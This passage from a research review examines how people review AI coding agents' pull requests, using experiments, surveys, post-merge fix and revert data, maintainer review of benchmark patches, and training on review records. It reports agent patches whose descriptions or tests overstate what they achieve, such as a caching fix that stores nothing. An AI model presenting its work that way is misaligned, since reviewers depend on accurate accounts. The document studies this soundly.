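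In an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues (2020), reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. As in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the length of their eye jumps didn't differ significantly.

Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants to check and repair code from a language model, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who were told searched more and did better on some measures. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the participants couldn't reliably recognise machine-written code on their own. A label may therefore help reviewers by giving them information they can't get from the code.

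Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a suggested code revision labelled as coming from either a person or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

| Experiment | Participants | Role given to the machine | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Sole author | Slightly fewer acceptances |
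| Bertram and colleagues | not given | Sole author | More attention to tests, less to code |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 | Author of code to repair | More checking, some better results |
| Gai and colleagues | one Chinese company | A person's tool | Author rated 9% less competent |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | A person's tool | None detected |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Author of segments in a file | Longer fixation |
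| Singh and colleagues | 385 | Author of a suggested revision | None detected |

The studies don't consistently show more distrust of autonomous AI than of people who use it. Gai and colleagues found a penalty for using AI as a tool, while Singh and colleagues found none for AI as an author. In 13 experiments on other kinds of work, Schilke and Reimann even found that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than an AI that did the same task alone.

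These studies also differ in their participants, outcomes and how capable the machines were at the time. A better test would randomly attribute the same change to an engineer, an engineer using AI, an agent working for a named engineer, or an agent alone. Reviewers on GitHub may react differently to identical code depending on whether the pull request comes from a developer's account or a bot account.

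### Finding planted defects

Singh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes, because some of the suggested revisions were incorrect and accepting one was a clear error. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. The label did not detectably change this effect.

The study may have missed a real effect of the label, even with its sample size. If the researchers split participants evenly, about 190 saw each label. With groups that size, a real difference of ten percentage points, such as 50% against 60%, would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. A comparison limited to incorrect revisions would be even more likely to miss a difference of that size.

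Accepting a suggested revision is also a much narrower task than reviewing an agent's pull request. The reviewer already knows which lines to look at and has one decision to make. In a full pull request, they first have to find the problem, which may be something the agent left out.

None of these experiments reports how many planted defects people find in agent-written changes, and no other published experiment seems to either. This is the main gap in the research on human review. Without a detection rate, we can't say whether a ten-minute review of an agent's pull request usually catches a serious bug.

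Two studies come close to measuring how well people find bugs in code they know came from AI. In Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft, three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in total, but the researchers report the number of comments, not the number of bugs found. Some participants left no comments even on code with bugs, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through. The lack of comments isn't encouraging, although people may take less care in an experiment than with code they're responsible for. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) examined how well 29 professional developers identified issues, but AI supplied a review to help them and wasn't presented as the code's author.

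Such a test already exists for AI reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific software and added 69 changes without planted defects for comparison. Of the defects, 47 reached code review, where the AI models tested each caught between 31 and 46. Each model also rejected between 0 and 40 of the comparison changes, and the three that caught the most defects also rejected the most comparison changes.

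A study of human reviewers would need both numbers, because a reviewer can catch every defect by rejecting everything. It would also have to examine the reasons for each rejection. Most objections to the comparison changes pointed to real weaknesses in the code or tests, so counting them all as false alarms would be unfair to the reviewer.

The choice of defects also matters. Khojah and colleagues planted faults such as a wrong variable or function call, which a reviewer can find by reading one file. An agent may instead write tidy code that solves the wrong problem or duplicates code elsewhere in the project. A realistic experiment would include real agent mistakes and reviewers who know the project.

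### Two surveys of the same people

Surveys can cover these larger judgements, but they rely on what people say they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* and a companion paper by the same team, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, appeared in October 2026. Each reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with identical figures for recruitment and experience. They almost certainly describe the same respondents, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

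The researchers emailed 516 reviewers from projects in AIDev and 3,357 other open-source developers, and also advertised on LinkedIn. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI:

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
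| Approves mainly after reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and documents the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Asks for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
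| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents used tests more for AI code but were less willing to approve it on the basis of tests. That makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. While 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI pull requests, respondents used about as many ways of checking for AI code (2.9 on average) as for human code (3.0), so they mostly reported checking differently.

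Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause a review with AI pull requests (29.3% of respondents) than with human ones (14.6%). The usual technical reasons, such as weak tests or logic respondents couldn't follow, were about equally common for both.

Distrust was common, but 35.2% of respondents trusted AI pull requests at least as much as human ones. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI pull requests were harder to approve, the most common reason was missing knowledge of the project (40.5%), and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. The label experiments used short, mostly self-contained pieces of code, so they could hardly test the most common concern.

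*Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines who does the extra work of reviewing AI-written pull requests. Of its respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Before starting a review, 66.5% required the CI checks or tests to pass, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of the change. Almost two-thirds (64.9%) said vague AI-written descriptions made them more likely to postpone or skip a review.

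Respondents also said how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once CI had passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
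| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for refactoring, where a reviewer has to believe that nothing else has changed. It was small for security-sensitive code because few respondents would accept such changes from anyone without an explanation.

If a contributor doesn't explain or test a change, the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do and whether it does it. Newcomers may be worse off too. Of the respondents who gave a usable answer about how their communication had changed, 27.7% said their reviews had become more direct or less educational. One had stopped writing "long educational comments" on what looked like unedited AI output.

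The order of the questions probably inflated some of these gaps. Respondents always answered the acceptance question about human code first, so they may have felt invited to name a difference when they reached the AI version, which also asked specifically about additional human explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats its acceptance gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Asking half the respondents about AI code first would show how much the order matters. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

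### A theory built from 3,100 documents

Surveys and experiments usually test one or two ideas at a time. Agarwal and colleagues tried to map how the effects relate to each other by analysing what practitioners write about code review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, filtered them for relevance, and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026.

A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. To avoid favouring one view, the researchers ran it with three sets of instructions: one neutral, one directing attention to harms and one directing attention to benefits. They then built the theory largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

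Most of the theory involves two factors, how closely people read and how skilled they are at reviewing. Agents produce more code, so reviewers have more to read and may start skimming. Polished code can further encourage skimming because it looks safe, whereas scepticism towards AI makes people read more closely. Even an attentive reviewer may struggle if nobody can explain why the code works the way it does.

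Over time, these effects can reinforce each other. Someone who skims a change learns little about how it works. When they review another change to the same code six months later, they understand it less well than if they had read the first one properly. They have also had less practice at finding subtle bugs. More agent code can therefore weaken later reviews even if the number of pull requests stops growing.

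Under the theory, whether AI makes review worse overall depends on what teams do, such as whether they give risky changes to experienced reviewers. The effects of fully automated review on code quality and security are contested, as is the effect of review policies on waiting times. Requiring human approval only for risky changes could shorten the wait, while requiring it for every change could lengthen it.

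Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test. Their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of these sources. A claim that appears in many posts may have spread from one popular article. The theory is most useful for deciding what to measure, such as reviewers' workload and their understanding of the code months later.

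The experiments offer limited support for parts of it. Khojah and colleagues' participants spent longer on labelled code, which fits the idea that scepticism leads to closer reading, though the highlighting and prompt could also have caused this. Singh and colleagues' result on complexity fits the broader concern that people accept more mistakes when a review is demanding. Neither experiment tested the long-term effects on skill and understanding.

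### What reviewers say and what they do

People are often wrong about what influences their reviews. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 participants said they used the same criteria for labelled and unlabelled code, but the researchers saw that even these people tended to glance at the labelled segments or the prompt. Many participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. They did spend longer on it, but their eyes moved through it in much the same way as through unlabelled code.

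Other eye-tracking research also suggests that reviewers may not report how they attend to information about the author. Butler and colleagues cite a study in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture but only 2% said they had. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, had 37 students review the same patches under the names of junior and senior authors. The students distributed their attention differently depending on the label but didn't report that it had influenced them, and their performance didn't differ significantly. I give this study less weight because part of its methods section describes a different experiment, on Copilot assistance.

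Repository records support some of what the survey respondents said. Fewer respondents ask for clarification on AI code than on human-written code, and in GitHub conversations about agent code, a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments contain a question. When respondents ranked review tasks by the time they take, they placed writing feedback lower for AI pull requests and running the code locally higher. Reviewers could therefore be checking agent pull requests more, even though these get less ordinary discussion.

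Many pull requests in AIDev were merged within six minutes, which is harder to reconcile with the survey. That leaves little time to run the code and reason through its critical cases, unless someone did so beforehand. But the survey mostly describes how reviewers judge work that somebody submits to them. It also came later than the AIDev records, and respondents may have described how they think they should review rather than how they actually do.

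For these reasons, the fact that 61.1% say they require more evidence doesn't show that agent pull requests get stricter reviews. To find out, researchers could observe real reviews, with the reviewers' permission, and record which files they open, whether they run the tests and how long they spend. The researchers could then ask the same reviewers how they checked each change and compare the answers with the recordings.

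## What happens to the code after it is merged

If review catches mistakes, pull requests that people examined closely should need fewer repairs after merging. Older studies of human-written code linked lower review coverage to more defects, but there is much less evidence about code written by agents. One study relates the amount of review to later fixes. No published study seems to compare reverts or security flaws between merged agent pull requests that were reviewed and those that were not.

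### Later fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* followed merged agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. For each one, the researchers listed any bug fix merged within the next 30 days that edited one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the fix repaired something the pull request had introduced. One researcher rechecked 60 of the model's positive judgments and agreed with 54.

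Possible fixes followed 22.9% of the agent pull requests, but confirmed fixes followed only 4.5%, so a later bug fix to the same file is weak evidence that a particular change was faulty.

Over the same period, 3.7% of merged pull requests from agents needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of those from humans. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true rates are probably higher, because the study misses bugs that took more than 30 days to fix or were fixed in a different file. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes for agent code, although a person may have found the bug and asked for the fix.

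Across all repositories, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had slightly less recorded review than the others. But within a repository, a pull request with ten times as much recorded review had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

The result across all repositories may partly reflect the mix of agents. Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes, at 5.5%, compared with 3.5% for Copilot. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

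People review risky changes more, so the result within repositories doesn't mean that review makes code worse. Suppose a project receives 100 risky changes, 20 of which contain a serious bug, and 100 routine changes, two of which do. Reviewers read all the risky changes and catch half the bugs, so ten of those changes need a later fix. Nobody reads the routine changes, and two need a fix. The reviewed changes need fixes five times as often, even though review halved the number of bugs in them.

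*Who Finishes the Job?* adjusts for the number of files changed, which is a poor measure of risk. A project could get a much clearer answer by randomly assigning a second reviewer to some routine agent changes and comparing the number of later fixes in the two groups.

An increase in bug fixes after a merge can also reflect higher overall activity. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without the label. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They were busier in general, so the extra fixes are weak evidence about the quality of the AI-written code.

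### Reverts and security warnings

A revert undoes an earlier change, so it should be a clearer sign of failure than a later edit. Kraishan looked for reverts within 90 days of merging in AIDev's detailed subset. The table sets these rates beside the confirmed fixes from *Who Finishes the Job?*

| Author | Confirmed fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
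| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | no comparable figure | 11.5% |

Codex looks worst on fixes and best on reverts. The Claude Code figures are rough because they come from 63 pull requests for fixes and 267 for reverts.

Kraishan's revert rates are probably too high. Kraishan searched the later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that looked like reverts, but describes no check that the revert undid that particular pull request, so a revert of someone else's change to the same file would count. Toub counted reverts of the pull requests themselves in dotnet/runtime and found rates below 1% for both Copilot and everyone else. Kraishan's figures may reflect how often a file is changed as much as the quality of the pull request, and they don't adjust for differences between repositories.

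Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate security problems, such as a password written directly into the code. These appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times larger than the other agents', so it had more lines that could match. The search included pull requests that projects never merged, and a match isn't a confirmed vulnerability.

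### How long agent code survives

Other researchers follow the code itself. They measure its survival (how much of it remains after a given time) or its churn (how much of it people or agents later change).

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found more churn in agent code than in human code. The researchers collected about 110,000 pull requests opened from June to August 2025 by people and five agents: Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. Codex alone opened about 1.1 million pull requests in that period, so they took only a sample of the busiest agents' pull requests to keep any one agent from dominating the data. They also included repositories with few stars, where most agent work takes place.

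*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) and an earlier study by the same team report opposite results. The earlier study tracked every line that agents and people had added in AIDev's pull requests. It found that projects kept agent code longer than human code, though the result depended on how the team measured survival. The two datasets contain different agents and projects, so the results could both be correct for their own samples.

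Claude Code had by far the lowest churn by Kraishan's measure, mostly because the measure divides by pull request size. Its median was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request had 495 changed lines and the median human one had 52, so its churn would have looked nearly ten times lower even if both had received the same number of follow-up commits.

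Even a perfect measure of survival wouldn't measure quality. A team that adds a new login method may have to rewrite good code it merged a month earlier, and bad code can survive for years if nobody uses it.

Researchers have used commit messages to separate corrections from ordinary development, but this method is error-prone. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites *Will It Survive?* (2026) as finding that later changes to agent code are more often corrections than later changes to human code. But the current text of *Will It Survive?* finds that people and agents change agent code for almost the same reasons as human code. It traces a false difference to keyword matching. For example, a search for "auth" also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add to their commits.

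### Quality warnings in merged bug fixes

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, studied 1,210 merged agent bug fixes from 206 Python repositories in AIDev. They used SonarQube, a static-analysis tool that checks code for likely problems without running it. They scanned each project just before and just after the merge and counted the new warnings.

| Agent | Merged fixes | Fixes with a new warning | Warnings per fix (mean) | Most warnings in one fix |
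|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 0.5 | 30 |
| Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 2.2 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 1.0 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 8.3 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 4.6 | 35 |

Judging by the paper's table, about 84% of the agents' bug fixes introduced no quality issues, although the paper says that such fixes frequently introduce them. A few pull requests account for many of the warnings, and one Cursor fix produced 233 of Cursor's 331. When the researchers divided the warnings by lines changed, they found no statistically significant difference between agents, although Cursor's median was still higher.

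Of the 1,190 new warnings, 89% were code smells, which are signs that code may be hard to maintain. Another 7% marked security-sensitive code that someone should check, and only 4% were likely bugs. The most common warning, with 212 cases, was about repeating the same piece of text instead of storing it once, which is rarely urgent. SonarQube put 41 of the 48 likely bugs in its highest severity class. Almost half of the likely bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which normally cause an error in Python as soon as the line runs.

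*Who Finishes the Job?* reports that Liu and colleagues (2026) found 22.7% of the static-analysis issues introduced by AI-written code still present in the latest version of the projects. The rest had disappeared, but a warning can disappear because developers deleted or rewrote the code for an unrelated reason. A remaining warning doesn't prove that the code fails, since the tool can be wrong and the line may never run. Static analysis also can't detect when a tidy change solves the wrong problem.

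Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written fixes for comparison, so their results don't show that agents do worse than people. They also didn't separate reviewed fixes from unreviewed ones. Peralta and colleagues found that most merged agent pull requests show no revision after feedback, so reviewers may never have discussed many of these problems.

### Duplicated code and the tone of reviews

An agent may write a new function that does the same job as an existing one. The new function can pass every test, but if someone later fixes a bug in one copy, the bug may remain in the other.

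Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplication in 617 pull requests to one Python repository, crewAI. They used embeddings to compare what functions do, matched each new function to the most similar existing one, and gave each pull request the similarity score of its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

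The difference is large, but it comes from one project. The score also depends on size, because a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a close match than one that adds a single function. Much of the duplicated code may also never have entered the project. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that in the first half of 2025, someone other than the author approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests in crewAI, compared with 205 of 284 human ones.

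Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Comments on agent work scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while comments on human work scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The paper reports no significance test for these differences. The researchers also didn't ask reviewers how they felt or compare comments on approved and rejected work. They therefore didn't measure whether reviewers feel better about approving agents' code even though it is worse, which is a popular reading of the paper.

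The classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion. People also write many short instructions to agents, which the classifier would probably label neutral. The researchers removed bot accounts, but that wouldn't have removed the AI-written reviews posted from a crewAI maintainer's account, and crewAI supplied 16% of the wider set.

The paper suggests that reviewers may review AI-written code less carefully because it looks plausible. That could be true, but testing it would require measuring both duplication and reviewers' reactions in the same pull requests, across many projects.

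### Speed-ups that few people measured

Developers can test whether a performance fix makes a program run faster or use less memory. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,262 such fixes by six agents, submitted up to October 2025. Projects had merged 57% of those no longer open. Only 15% of the merged fixes came with any measurement, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. This small difference is mostly due to which agents wrote the fixes. Reviewers asked for a measurement in just 3% of rejections.

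The best predictor of whether a fix was merged was the project's record of merging agent pull requests. Projects that had merged no more than 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Merged fixes also deleted more old code relative to what they added than rejected fixes did. Merged and rejected fixes didn't clearly differ in the kind of inefficiency they addressed, their tests, or whether they included a measurement.

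In crewAI, for instance, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in the instructions sent to a language model. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got an approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

To see whether merged fixes worked, the researchers rebuilt 30 of them and timed the old and new versions at three workload sizes:

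- 18 were faster by at least 5% and met any figure that the pull request had claimed.
- 3 were faster but fell short of the claimed figure.
- 6 showed no significant gain.
- 3 were slower.

In 14 of the 30, the new version also behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. One change to the java-util library replaced a simple search with a binary search. The new search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys but 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's test. It also failed to find a key if someone had added the keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

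The tests included in the pull requests could rarely have caught these problems. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it, so they couldn't show that the new code was faster. In four cases, the tests failed on the merged code.

A reviewer might have caught the error in one Codex fix to wavesurfer.js, an audio display library, just by reading the change. The fix was supposed to store some data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. The 19-line change checked for stored data but never stored any, so the program still did the calculation every time. The project's owner merged it after four minutes without a comment.

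The researchers picked the 30 fixes because they changed a test and were easy to build and run, which favoured small changes whose gains are easily lost. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes and reproduced the claimed gain in only six, but they used a different method, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether maintainers can recognise a fix that works. Nor did they report whether the reviewed fixes among the 30 did better than the unreviewed ones.

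### Maintainers' judgement of patches that passed the tests

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested more directly what human judgement adds to automatic tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues in which an agent writes a patch for each issue and automatic tests check whether the patch solves it. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and decided whether they would accept it or request changes.

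The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for differences in taste, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 34 / 68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, problems that tests normally can't detect.

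The 68% shows that a maintainer's verdict is an imperfect measure of quality too. But the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of their objections must have been minor. When METR counted any patch that met this threshold as a success, the adjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers stayed about the same.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request may check for one solution and reject others that work. This problem doesn't seem to have affected METR's result much. Maintainers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

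The agents had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, so many rejected patches might have needed only another round of work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. The tasks were also small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

The maintainers also worked under unusual conditions. They couldn't use CI, although they knew the patches had passed tests. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Everyday reviewers have less time and less reason to be thorough, so they probably catch fewer of these problems.

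## What review records could contribute to agent training

Suppose an agent fixes a bug and, along the way, writes its own function for reading dates. A reviewer comments that the project already has one. The agent switches to the existing function, and a maintainer merges the pull request. A company that trains coding models could use this record in four ways:

1. Score the agent's work as a success because the project merged it.
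2. Teach the model to prefer the revised code to the first version.
3. Use the comment to train a model that criticises code.
4. Write "use the existing date function" in a file that agents read before they start work.

The first three change the model, while the fourth changes only its instructions. Researchers have shown that merged pull requests and users' reactions can improve coding models, but there is much less evidence that people's reviews of agent work can do the same.

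### Merges as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For pull requests, the obvious reward is 1 for a merge and 0 for a rejection. No published system seems to have trained a coding agent this way. The closest systems use merges to select training examples, or use other user reactions as the reward.

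In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used merges to select training examples. They collected public GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, kept only merged pull requests, and filtered out bots and unusable changes, which left about 11 million. For training, they chose bug fixes with a linked issue. For each bug, the model read the issue and the relevant code, then wrote 16 attempts at a fix. Attempts in the wrong format scored −1, and the rest scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely their text matched the merged patch.

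The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for a model of its size in February 2025. But its reward gives a low score to a correct fix that is written differently from the merged one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that text similarity scores below 0.5 were an unreliable guide, and that asking a language model whether the two patches meant the same thing worked better.

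In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce merged changes, without reinforcement learning. Of the 16.4 million pull requests they collected, 25.1% looked like bot activity and 24.5% were unmerged or unapproved. 18.6% passed every filter, and about 2 million went into training. The trained model scored 12.3 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the ordinary version of the same model. Some of that gain may come from a second round of training on other data.

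Neither project learned anything from rejections. The best example of training on people's reactions comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These small gains come from real use, but the users were directing the agent themselves, so the results aren't evidence about independent review.

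For Copilot's inline suggestions, the edits it proposes while someone types, Microsoft instead used a language model to grade each suggestion as pass or fail and used that grade as the reward, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The developers then ran A/B tests to see how often people accepted or dismissed the suggestions.

### Code before and after a comment

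In the date example, the first version and the revised one form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses such pairs without needing a numerical reward. For each pair, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability the model being trained assigns to a piece of code, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the model makes the better version more likely relative to the worse one.

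DPO works on code, but the published preference pairs mostly come from test results. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, the better version passed the tests and the worse one failed. Pairing the code from before and after a human review comment is still a proposal, but an attractive one, because a model can't learn from tests to reuse an existing function.

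Such pairs are scarce. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, reviewers visibly helped with about 8% of merged agent pull requests, after adjusting for the mix of agents. At that rate, AIDev's detailed subset would contain roughly 1,900 of them, while one existing DPO dataset has 59,000 pairs. The later version may also contain unrelated changes, so a developer would need to isolate the lines that address the comment. If the aim is for the model to write the better code without being told, the comment must also be left out of its input.

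Leaving the reviewer's comment in the training data teaches a different skill, which is carrying out a reviewer's request. This use has reached production at Google, where developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments, according to a study by Frömmgen and colleagues cited by Rahman and colleagues. In research by Tufano and colleagues, a system correctly implemented up to 31% of comments. Both figures measure how well a system responds to feedback, so they don't show that agents make fewer mistakes in the first place.

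### Training a critic

Developers can also use review comments to train a model to find problems in new code. Zhu and colleagues list a 2022 dataset, CodeReview, with 534,000 examples from 1,161 repositories. Deciding which comments a model should imitate is harder than finding enough of them.

Training could favour review comments that people acted on. *RbtAct* (2026) does this for reviews of scientific papers, using DPO to make a model prefer comments that led authors to revise their work over those that authors argued against or deflected. The same method could work for code, where later commits show whether the author made a change.

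*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes two code-review systems whose makers already measure whether developers act on the comments. Google's AutoCommenter flags violations of written best practices, and developers resolve an estimated 40% of its comments. BitsAI-CR uses a specially trained model to check code against 219 rules, and its makers retire rules whose comments are accurate but ignored.

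A critic trained only to get its comments resolved may learn to ask for easy changes. An author can rename a variable in seconds, but a comment about a flawed design may lead to a long argument and no change. Authors may also comply just to get their code merged. The share of comments that people resolve is therefore useful for detecting noise but a poor measure of which comments matter.

### Comments turned into written rules

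Many projects keep a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Adding a rule to it doesn't require training the model, and people can read, correct or delete the rule. Watanabe and colleagues recommend such files because much of the revision in their sample of Claude Code pull requests concerned project expectations that someone could have written down beforehand.

Asada and colleagues followed this process at GA technologies, a Japanese company, using a review system called Kleene that they built there. Its pipeline works as follows:

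1. It collects comments from merged pull requests and discards those that seem too specific or unimportant.
2. It asks a model to review the original code up to three times without seeing the human comment.
3. If the model never raises the same issue, the pipeline drafts a rule from the comment.
4. It checks that a reviewer with the rule comments on both the original code and a made-up example.

The second step is sensible, because a rule adds little if the model would have flagged the problem without it. But the pipeline never checks whether a rule also triggers comments on code that is fine.

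During 65 days in mid-2026, 464 rules had a chance to be used. Kleene cited 259 of them as a reason for later comments, 195 led to a comment that the system didn't withhold, and 94, about a fifth of the total, led to one with a recorded code change. The study can't show whether the rules without a recorded change were bad, never relevant, or relevant but overlooked.

The rules also went beyond what reviewers had written. The researchers examined 56 clauses from 12 rules that later comments had relied on. Only two clauses appeared explicitly in the original discussion, 38 added conditions to something in it, and 16 had no source the researchers could find. In one case, a reviewer had asked for limits on the number of IDs in a request. The rule added a general explanation about work that grows with the number of items, and two months later Kleene used that explanation to object to notifications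 inside a loop. The objection may have been a good one, but it came largely from the model rather than the reviewer.

The evidence that such rules stop repeated mistakes is weaker. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) report that nine kinds of error did not recur after their team wrote rules against them. They count 74 "exposures", but an exposure is any later work session, even one in which the agent had no opportunity to make the mistake. They did not compare these results with work done without the rules. They also state in the abstract that all the rules came from review feedback, but in their breakdown only 11 of the 18 main rules did, 7 from human reviewers and 4 from review bots.

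In controlled experiments, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that instruction files didn't generally help agents complete tasks and raised the cost by over 20% on average. A second controlled study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 trials with Claude Code and Codex. Both studies judged the code by whether it passed tests, which rarely check whether it follows a project's conventions. Agents in Gloaguen's study did follow the instructions, so the files could still save reviewers some work.

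The best positive result comes from a related system. GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes notes that Copilot's agents write as they work or review code. Each note cites the code that supports it, and the agent checks the citation before using the note. In an A/B test, projects merged 90% of Copilot's pull requests when the agent had these notes and 83% when it didn't. The gain is large, but a merge doesn't show that the code was better, and the notes don't come only from human comments.

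The citation check addresses the risk that agents will follow outdated rules. A rule such as "use print() for progress messages" may remain in the instruction file after the project has adopted a logging library. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) finds that agents tend to follow the old rule even when the current code contradicts it. Someone therefore has to maintain the file, and that work often falls to reviewers. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), 78% of AI-written changes to instruction files still involved a human.

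### What a rejection tells the model

Giving every rejected pull request a reward of 0 treats each rejection as the agent's failure. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, the evidence supports that for 126 of 353 rejections (35.7%). Excluding the 117 rejections with no explanation raises the share to 53.4% (126 of 236), but nearly half the zero rewards would still go to pull requests that projects closed for other reasons.

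Random errors of this kind mostly slow training down. If projects merge 80% of sound changes and 40% of flawed ones, sound changes receive an average reward of 0.8 and flawed ones 0.4. The model still learns to prefer sound code, but it needs more examples than it would with fully correct labels.

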